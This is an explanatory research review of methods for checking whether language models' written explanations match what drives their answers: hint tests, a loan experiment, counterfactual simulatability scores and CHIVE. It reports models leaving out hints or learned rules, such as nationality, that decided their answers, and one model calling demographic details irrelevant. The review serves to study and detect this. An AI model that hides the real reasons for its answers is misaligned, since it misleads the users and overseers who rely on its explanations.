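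These failures are weak evidence about honesty. The prompts contained 32 labelled strings, and Sherburn and colleagues found that a person could work out any of the rules from 16. GPT-3 therefore failed to state rules that it could have worked out from the examples, without any knowledge of its own workings. GPT-4 may have worked out the rule from the examples as an outsider would, so its success doesn't show that it knew how it had labelled the strings. They treat success as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

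Most of this work was finished by June 2023, and the evidence on newer models is less direct. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests whether models can discover rules in text games, state them and act on them. Across 48 combinations of model and task, better statements of the rules went with more efficient play, with a rank correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed the pattern most clearly. But capable models are probably better at both stating rules and playing, so the correlation doesn't establish that any one model acted on the rule it stated. Some models may also have succeeded by retrieving examples they had already seen, in which case they had no general rule to state. Mayne and colleagues' test of GPT-5.2 on a traffic dilemma also shows that a recent model's stated principle can fail on the first input that distinguishes it from a rival principle.

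### Hint tests

A hint test compares just two rules. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. Suppose the model changes its answer to D, but its reasoning discusses only the subject of the question. The stated rule is then "choose the answer that the facts support", and the rival is "choose the answer that the cue points to". The facts are the same both times, so a model following the stated rule would not change its answer.

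The model may also change its answer by chance or because of the different wording, in which case it leaves nothing out by not mentioning the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that these effects alone changed 1% to 5% of answers, whereas their cues usually changed 10% to 30%. In the worst case, where the rates are 5% and 10%, up to half the changes might have nothing to do with the cue. Even then, the share is probably nearer a sixth, because only about one accidental change in three would land on the answer the cue points to.

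Chua and Evans counted how often models described the cue's influence when it changed their answers. When the cue was the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length before answering, did so 59% of the time. The related DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training, did so 7% of the time. The rates for Google's and Alibaba's reasoning models were 68% and 47%. When the cue was a black square beside an answer, the rates for the three reasoning models were only 17% to 35%. When the user replied "Are you sure?", hardly any model said that this was why it had changed its answer.

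Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) used six types of hint to test whether models mention the hints that influence their answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Responses that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief. Rewarding correct answers to hard maths and coding problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. When models were instead rewarded for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, they learned to do so over 99% of the time, but in most of the set-ups they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

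In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six types of hint. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

DeepSeek-R1's average was 74.8% in this study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests three possible reasons: more explicit hints, a changed version of the model, and a judge that used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge does affect the figure. Young scored the same responses both with Claude Sonnet 4 and with a pipeline that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models.

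| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question includes the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
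| Someone took the answer from a database without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledge the professor's influence either about half the time or almost always, depending on the judge. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models with Claude as the judge and first with the pipeline. The results differ partly because a keyword search would accept a response that mentions the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

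Noise explains part of the low rate for the earlier-conversation hint. That hint changed only 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the stolen-answer hint, so accidental changes make up a larger share of its cases. If 5% of answers change by accident and a third of those land on the hinted answer, accidental changes would account for about 15% of its cases, which is too few to explain a rate as low as 35.5%.

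A hint test is easy to run and interpret because the researcher plants the rival rule and knows exactly where the rules disagree. But this also means it tests only for the planted rule. The questions are also easy enough that a model can often answer them without relying on its written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers note that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasons.

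### A learned rule that the reasoning leaves out

The loan-approval experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* comes closer to a real audit, because the rival rule is one the model learned in training. The researchers gave descriptions of loan applicants to a small chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to write out its reasoning and then approve or reject each loan. Training rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The reward depended on the format and the recommendation, so training did not encourage the model to hide its reasons.

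After training, about 99.5% of the model's recommendations on 2,000 new applicants matched the nationality rule. Its reasoning contained "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, usually while summarising the application and never as a reason for the recommendation.

In one pair, the applicants had the same finances, including a deficit of $1,090 a year. In its reasoning, the model called the deficit a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American. A tester who only read the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. A tester who had listed nationality as a possible rule could detect it with very few queries, using cases where the nationality and finances rules predict different answers. At a 0.5% error rate, each answer that matches the nationality rule multiplies the odds in its favour by 199, so two such answers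 favour it by almost 40,000 to 1.

A chat model might avoid citing nationality because its earlier training discouraged that, so the researchers repeated the experiment with gender, age, education, occupation or net income as the deciding factor. The model learned nearly all of these rules, but its reasoning seldom gave the deciding factor as a reason, except when approval depended on having a positive net income. After training, the model cited a factor somewhat more often if citing it had tended to accompany correct answers beforehand, and somewhat less often if not. The researchers call the work preliminary. It covers one small model, and they found it hard to define when a response really uses a factor as a reason.

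### Measuring the effect of each concept

Many decisions depend on several factors at once, so a test that only chooses between two rules can be too crude. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects the model's answer with how often its explanations cite that concept.

For a question *x* and a concept *C*, such as the applicants' genders, a second language model writes versions of the question with other values of *C*, or with that information removed. The *causal concept effect* is the average change in the distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

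CE(*x*, *C*) = average over the edited versions *x*′ of Σ P(*y* | *x*′) ln [P(*y* | *x*′) / P(*y* | *x*)].

CE is zero if the edits don't change how often the model gives each answer *y*. The *explanation-implied effect*, EE, is the share of explanations, for the original and edited questions, that present the concept as having influenced the answer. Faithfulness on a question is the correlation between CE and EE across the question's concepts, so it is high if the explanations cite the influential concepts and leave out the rest.

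In the complaint example, suppose a model with a 10% error rate receives a long message that mentions a hazard and a child. Its explanations always refer only to whether a hazard is present, so the implied effects of hazard, child and length are 1, 0 and 0. The tester removes one feature at a time.

| Rule the model follows | Effect of hazard | Effect of child | Effect of length | Correlation with the explanation |
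|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hazard) | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B (child) | 0 | 1.76 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C (hazard and child) | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D (hazard or child) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| E (length) | 0 | 0 | 1.76 | −0.5 |

Rule C correctly gets partial credit. Under Rule D, changing one concept at a time misses the effect of the hazard and the child, because it appears only when both are removed. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once in future work.

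Estimating all these effects takes many queries. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version of a question, which is still few for comparing two distributions, so they used a Bayesian hierarchical model, in which each estimate also draws on data about similar effects. It assumes that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size across the dataset, although the direction can differ. If gender strongly affects most answers in a hiring task, a noisy estimate of the size of its effect on one question moves closer to the others.

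They also pooled the correlations. They rescaled CE and EE to have the same spread, so the correlation equals the slope of a line fitted through the points. Each question gets its own slope, but all the slopes share a prior centred on an average for the dataset, and that average is the overall score. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. For GPT-4o, the three concepts in this question had effects of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.64, and the explanations cited them at rates of 1, 0 and 0. The plain correlation is −0.5, and pooling changes the estimate to −0.34.

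Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the overall scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |

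The oldest model, GPT-3.5, has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking could easily be wrong. A more useful finding is that on the social bias questions, both GPT models' explanations almost always cited what the people were doing and almost never their social identity, regardless of which had affected the answer.

The bake-sale question asks which man is generally incompetent. The models nearly always answered "undetermined", and the GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. If ambiguity were the only reason, their answers should have stayed the same when the men's wealth was removed from the question, but both GPT models then often chose the man who had asked for help. A rule such as "don't choose when the question mentions social identity" fits both sets of answers better, and the researchers attribute this behaviour to safety training. Claude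 still answered "undetermined" after the change, which is consistent with the ambiguity explanation.

In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, although it had the largest effect of any concept, at 0.32. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the effects. In the bake-sale question, all three concepts had an effect of only 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was almost nothing to explain, yet Claude's score was 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. The tester should therefore check the size of the effects before interpreting a score. GPT-4o also made some mistakes in writing the edits.

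### What a mismatch shows

If a rival rule predicts the model's outputs clearly better than the stated rule, the explanation does not describe what the model does. Before looking for a cause in the model, the tester should check whether the edits to the inputs changed anything besides the intended concept. *Biases in the Blind Spot* used a language model to check each set of edits this way, which removed 42% of the candidate concepts.

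A stated rule may fail to match the model's outputs because it is poorly worded. If the model stated the rule as "hazard" but applied "hazard that has already hurt someone", a follow-up question with precise alternatives should reveal the difference, and the tester can then check the revised rule on new messages. Sometimes no short sentence describes the rule accurately. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave models categories such as "blue or small, but not both". The models matched people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian programs built from logical operators, but seemed to infer different kinds of rules. A model might use something that works like "or" in only some cases, so even its best English summary would be wrong on some inputs.

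Another possible cause is poor self-knowledge. GPT-3's failure to recognise the right rule when given two options suggests this, since vague wording can't explain that failure.

To show concealment, a tester needs evidence that the model had the information and left it out. Young compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the answers they give the user. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but an answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to include it. Concealment would be much clearer if a model acknowledged the hint's influence in its reasoning and then denied it when asked directly.

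Training can also lead a model to leave things out of its explanations without any intent to hide them. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, as a stand-in for the scoring models that developers use in training. It strongly preferred responses that left out the cue. A model trained on such scores would tend to leave the cue out of its explanations, whether or not the cue had driven its answers.

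It therefore helps to record separately whether the model cites a factor, says nothing about it, or denies that it mattered. The system in *Biases in the Blind Spot* counts a denial as a mention. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such details do change its decisions, the statement is false and more misleading than silence, but the system would group it with an honest admission.

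### What a match shows

If the stated rule beats every listed rival, it predicts the model's outputs on the kinds of input tested, which is often all the company needs. But this doesn't show that the model reached its answers by the reasoning it wrote down. A model could also correctly state a sensible rule, such as escalating hazards, by guessing what would be sensible. Correctly stating an odd rule is better evidence of self-knowledge, provided the prompt doesn't contain examples that reveal the rule.

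In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) use a very simple case to study whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They trained small networks to solve problems such as 2 × 9 − 19 by writing an intermediate step, 18 − 19, and then the answer, 96, with all arithmetic modulo 97. A network might compute the answer from the intermediate step, or it might ignore the step and use the original problem. Both methods produce the same text, so reading more correct solutions can't show which one a network uses.

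Changing the intermediate step can show whether a network uses it. If the researcher replaces 18 with 50, a network that uses the step will answer 31, and one that ignores it will still answer 96. Networks trained on data with few errors used the step, but once errors in the intermediate steps of the training data passed a threshold, the networks learned to ignore those steps. With error-free data, the networks used the step even though ignoring it would have been equally accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward the simpler calculation.

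In the loan experiment, the researchers used the same kind of intervention on 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality. They switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt but kept the original reasoning, and about 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The written reasoning therefore drove most of the recommendations, even though it did not state the rule the model followed. Nationality influenced the reasoning the model wrote, which then influenced the recommendation.

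Editing the applicant's nationality and letting the model write new reasoning reveals the real rule. A tester who edited only the reasoning would have concluded that it was faithful. The tester needs both experiments to check the whole explanation, but someone who can only send messages may not be able to insert text into the model's reasoning, which editing it requires.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar argument about descriptions of a model's internal states. A common test of a description is whether the state can be reconstructed from it. A description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the state does, because it only has to identify the state. To find out whether the description is true, researchers have to alter the state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

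## Scoring explanations by how well they predict new answers

A tester can also score an explanation without first rewriting it as a rule, so this method works even on explanations too loose to state as one. The tester shows the explanation to an observer, who may be a person or another language model, and checks whether it helps the observer predict the audited model's answers to related inputs. Researchers call this property *counterfactual simulatability*. The score also depends on what the observer already knows and which inputs the tester picks.

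### Two predictions for each input

The test has five steps:

1. The audited model answers an input and explains its answer.
2. The tester picks a counterfactual input, which resembles the original but differs from it in some way.
3. The observer sees the original input, the model's answer and the counterfactual input, and predicts the model's next answer.
4. The observer predicts again, this time with the explanation.
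5. The audited model answers the counterfactual input, and the tester marks both predictions.

The observer has to predict what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. Over many inputs, the tester gets an accuracy without the explanations, *a*₀, and an accuracy with them, *a*₁. The difference is the simulatability gain. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain possible, and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

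NSG = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative value means that they made predictions less accurate. For GPT-5.2, observers predicted 72.50% of answers correctly without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%, which means that the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

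The division makes a large difference when the observer already does well. A rise from 50% to 60% gives an NSG of 20%, while a rise from 85% to 95% gives 67%. If *a*₀ is very close to 1, a few lucky predictions can change the NSG greatly.

### How the choice of inputs changes the score

Suppose the model in the complaint example always follows rule B (escalate if the message mentions a child). It escalates a long message that mentions a hazard and a child, and gives the hazard as its reason. Without the explanation, a naive observer expects it to escalate everything. With the explanation, the observer applies rule A and expects it to escalate messages that mention a hazard.

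| Follow-up messages | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with a hazard and a child, half with neither | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Equal numbers of all four combinations | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half with only a hazard, half with only a child | 50% | 0% | −1 |

The same false explanation can score anywhere from perfect to the worst possible, depending on the test set. The first set resembles the company's files, where hazards and children always occur together. The third contains only messages on which rules A and B disagree, the kind a tester would choose by expected information gain (EIG).

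The NSG also depends on the observer. An observer who already assumed that hazards affect the model's answers would predict the whole first set correctly without the explanation, leaving no room for improvement. The NSG would then be 0/0, which is undefined.

Mayne and colleagues take most of their inputs from tables of real data, such as patient records. They sort numbers into ranges, so that an age becomes "between 50 and 59", and pair each case with others that differ from it in at most two features. Using real cases avoids the impossible ones that automatic editing can produce. One method they tried, which changes one concept at a time, produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Allowing two differences lets them test whether an explanation covers features that work together, as in rule C.

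They also balance the cases around each original so that some have the same true label (for example, heart disease) and others have the opposite one. This makes the model's answer more likely to change but doesn't guarantee it, because the labels record what happened to the patient and the models were often wrong. A model that gives every patient the same diagnosis would be easy to predict even with perfectly balanced labels.

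The NSG also depends on how much the new inputs differ from the original. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, it fell steadily as more features could differ. An explanation of one decision describes nearby cases best, so a tester can raise the score by choosing inputs close to the original.

The researchers also tried questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to write the edited versions. NSG fell from 35.6% in the main experiment to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B, and from 34.9% to 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The topic of the questions and the source of the edits both changed, so either could explain the drop.

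### Explanations from 18 models

For the main experiment, published in February 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six datasets, the task is to make a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether an employee will leave or whether someone earns more than $50,000. The seventh contains traffic dilemmas like the one in which GPT-5.2 contradicted its stated principle. Five language models served as observers, and the researchers averaged the results across them.

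Explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The table shows six of them. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
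| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The NSG also varied widely between tasks, at 42.8% for diabetes predictions and only 6.0% for the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted its answers better without its explanations.

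Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column egregiously unfaithful, and report a rate of 5% to 15% across models. That label is slightly too strong, because the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong anyway. But the observers' errors aren't independent. If five observers were each wrong 20% of the time independently, all five would be wrong together in only 0.03% of cases. Most of these cases must therefore have a cause that the observers shared, such as a misleading explanation or an unusual answer from the model.

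Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. An observer who knew each model's most common answer to every input would achieve an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the actual 35.6% and 34.9%.

In the breast cancer data, all five observers were 1.83 times as likely to be wrong when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. In the income data, differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect on this rate. The researchers conclude that most of these failures reflect difficulty explaining technical judgements, not attempts to hide bias. This doesn't contradict Matton and colleagues' finding that explanations leave out social identity, because their questions were designed to reveal social bias and the two tests here most similar to theirs had low scores.

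### Does it matter who wrote the explanation?

An explanation might help only by reminding the observer which features usually matter, which any competent model could do. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each of the five families.

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
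|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, but the substitute provided about 90% of the benefit. A high NSG is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify how it reached its answer.

In one case from the remaining tenth, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The counterfactual employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five observers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

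Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to self-knowledge. They note that it also appears for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning that they could later summarise. Alternatively, a model's general beliefs about why people leave jobs may shape both its answer and its explanation. It could then describe those beliefs accurately without knowing how it reached this particular answer.

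### CHIVE

Patient records come with a short list of named features, but most requests to a language model don't. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, study behaviour in open-ended conversations with an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** CHIVE collects 30 responses from the audited model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users.
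2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
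4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced that to 1 in 30.

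Further experiments showed that the error depended mainly on the names "min" and "max" appearing together. Replacing only "min" with "offset" made about 93% of responses correct, and replacing only "max" with "a" made 83% correct. The error still appeared in 73% of responses even with a comment explaining what each value did. Like rule C in the complaint example, the final explanation requires two features at once.

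Karvonen and colleagues don't assume that these explanations are right, so they test with claims about single edits, such as "renaming the values would change how often Gemma makes this mistake by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims in between. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 13 points, so this gap excludes most borderline cases. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying.

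Each test-set investigation cost about $1.90 in investigator and judge fees. Investigations for training data, which used fewer responses and experiments, cost about $0.90 each. Neither figure includes the cost of running the audited model. At these prices, a tester who can query the model should usually run the edit rather than ask for a prediction of its result. Predictions matter for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Researchers can use CHIVE to check methods on easier questions first.

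### Three tools that gave no help

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into a few labeled features.

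An observer model read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The table shows the chance that the observer gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. There were 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Observer | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
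|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two tools made Gemini noticeably worse. The result was the same when the researchers audited a second model, changed the number of tool calls, or restored claims they had filtered out as vague or unreliable.

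The observers used the tools' output. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because it predicted no effect more often. The tool's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

The same kinds of tool have helped in audits of models with planted flaws. A planted flaw often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which makes it easy to spot. In natural cases like Gemma's mistake, the cause is in the prompt, and the observer has to work out which part matters.

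### Teaching a model to predict its own changes

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model saw one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and learned to answer "yes" or "no". On new investigations, both models improved substantially and predicted their own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 could from the same conversation. This held even for simulated conversations from a source absent from the training data.

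They then tried the trained models on hint tests, which were also absent from training. The question was whether the model's answer would change if the hint were removed. Each cell shows the rate of "yes" answers when the hint had made a difference, then the rate when it had not.

| Audited model | Who predicts | Hint: user's opinion | Hint: exam question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | itself, untrained | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
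| Qwen3-8B | itself, trained | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | Opus 4.8 | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | itself, untrained | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | itself, trained | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Opus 4.8 | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no, so their answers were nearly useless. Training improved both, but the large model still missed most of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer.

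Better predictions don't prove that a model can inspect itself, because it may just have learned how models like it tend to behave. The researchers checked this by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on equal amounts of data about each other. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model predicted it.

This may be consistent with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations. The outside models in their study had never studied the model whose answers the observers were predicting, whereas Karvonen and colleagues gave the outside model almost 24,000 examples of the other model's behaviour. A model's explanation may well contain information that an outside model lacks, even if the outside model could learn the same things from enough examples.

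Training the models to write full explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. Weak observers predicted better after reading the trained models' explanations, but strong observers predicted worse, because the explanations confidently described effects that often didn't exist.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) try to improve the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They run the model on pairs of related questions and ask an observer model to predict the answer to one question from the reasoning on the other. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the observer predicts correctly. They then train the first model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely. They repeat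 this process for up to six rounds.

Each training run used one of two kinds of question pairs. In the hint setting, one question contains a hint and the other doesn't. In the general setting, a language model writes a related question, for example by asking for the "least" instead of the "most". The headline gain was 35 points in the hint setting and about 2 points in the general setting.

The two numbers measure different things. For general questions, Hase and Potts report ordinary accuracy. For hints, they report the geometric mean of two rates: how often the observer is right when a hint mattered, and how often it is right when a hint didn't matter. Suppose hints matter in 20% of cases, and training raises the first rate from 20% to 80% while the second stays at 95%. The geometric mean rises from 44% to 87%, but accuracy rises only from 80% to 92%.

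The hint setting is also much easier, because the reasoning only has to show whether one known hint decided the answer. For a general question, the reasoning has to contain whatever a reader would need to predict the model's answer to a question it hasn't seen. In the hint setting, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote openly after training that it would adjust its answer to match the user's opinion. On one dataset, the observer's rate of recognising influential hints rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

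Useful training examples are also harder to produce for general questions. Rewriting nearly always succeeded with hints, but its success rate levelled off at 70% to 80% for general questions. Hase and Potts also kept only general questions on which the observer and the audited model disagreed about the correct answer. This leaves room for good reasoning to help, but the reasoning has to outweigh the observer's own answer.

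Even the 2-point gain overstates how much the reasoning improved. On two of the four main datasets, the reasoning's contribution to accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3.0 on the other. On the remaining two, the model's answers became easier to predict even without the reasoning. A fifth dataset, a broad test of knowledge, showed no gain.

Models learn a narrow skill from training in the hint setting. The score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B rose from 35% to 70% on new hints that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. The gains also did not transfer between the hint setting and general questions. A model that improves greatly on hint tests may therefore explain its other decisions no better than before.

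### Human observers

Most of these observers are language models, although the explanations are usually meant for people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

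The gain amounts to about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. The increase in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel surer without being more accurate will check less. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

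The researchers generated the follow-up questions in seven ways. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up added background facts and by 4 when it replaced a key term with a related one. When three language models wrote the follow-ups freely, accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. With only 100 predictions of each kind, these differences are uncertain.

Two language models that also acted as observers appeared to benefit much more. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. But these observers could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so a high score with a model as the observer is poor evidence that an explanation will help a customer or a manager.

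### Highlighted text and written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares model-written explanations with *feature attributions*, which estimate how much each part of the input affected the output. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs.

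| Explanation given to the observer | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| That sentence plus its most influential words | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| The model's justification, written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The influential text, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
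| The most influential words only | −1.1 to +0.6 |

Quoting the right sentence was more useful than a fluent paraphrase or the model's own justification. But the follow-up is a new question rather than a small edit of the first, so an explanation can help just by repeating facts from the passage. In one example, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention that office. The observer could get the answer from that statement without learning anything about how the model decides.

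The researchers' check supports this reading. When they used Llama 3 8B's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point rise in predicting Llama's own answers.

### Why the findings disagree

The most direct conflict is between two studies. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped for all 18 models. Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B before any special training, in addition to the three tools. These explanations helped none of five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8.

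| Study | Task | Observer | Related inputs | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | predictions from named features, and traffic dilemmas | five language models | mostly real cases that differ in one or two features | NSG of 11% to 37% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | unexpected behaviour in conversations | five language models | edits with a large effect or almost none | no gain before training |
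| Hase and Potts, general questions | logic, ethics and law | a language model | new questions chosen to surprise the observer | 1.5 points before training on two datasets |
| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | general knowledge | 28 people | seven kinds of reworded question | 2 points |
| Hong and Roth, passages | reading comprehension | a language model | another question on the same passage | 18 to 24 points for reasoning, 3 to 4 for later justifications |

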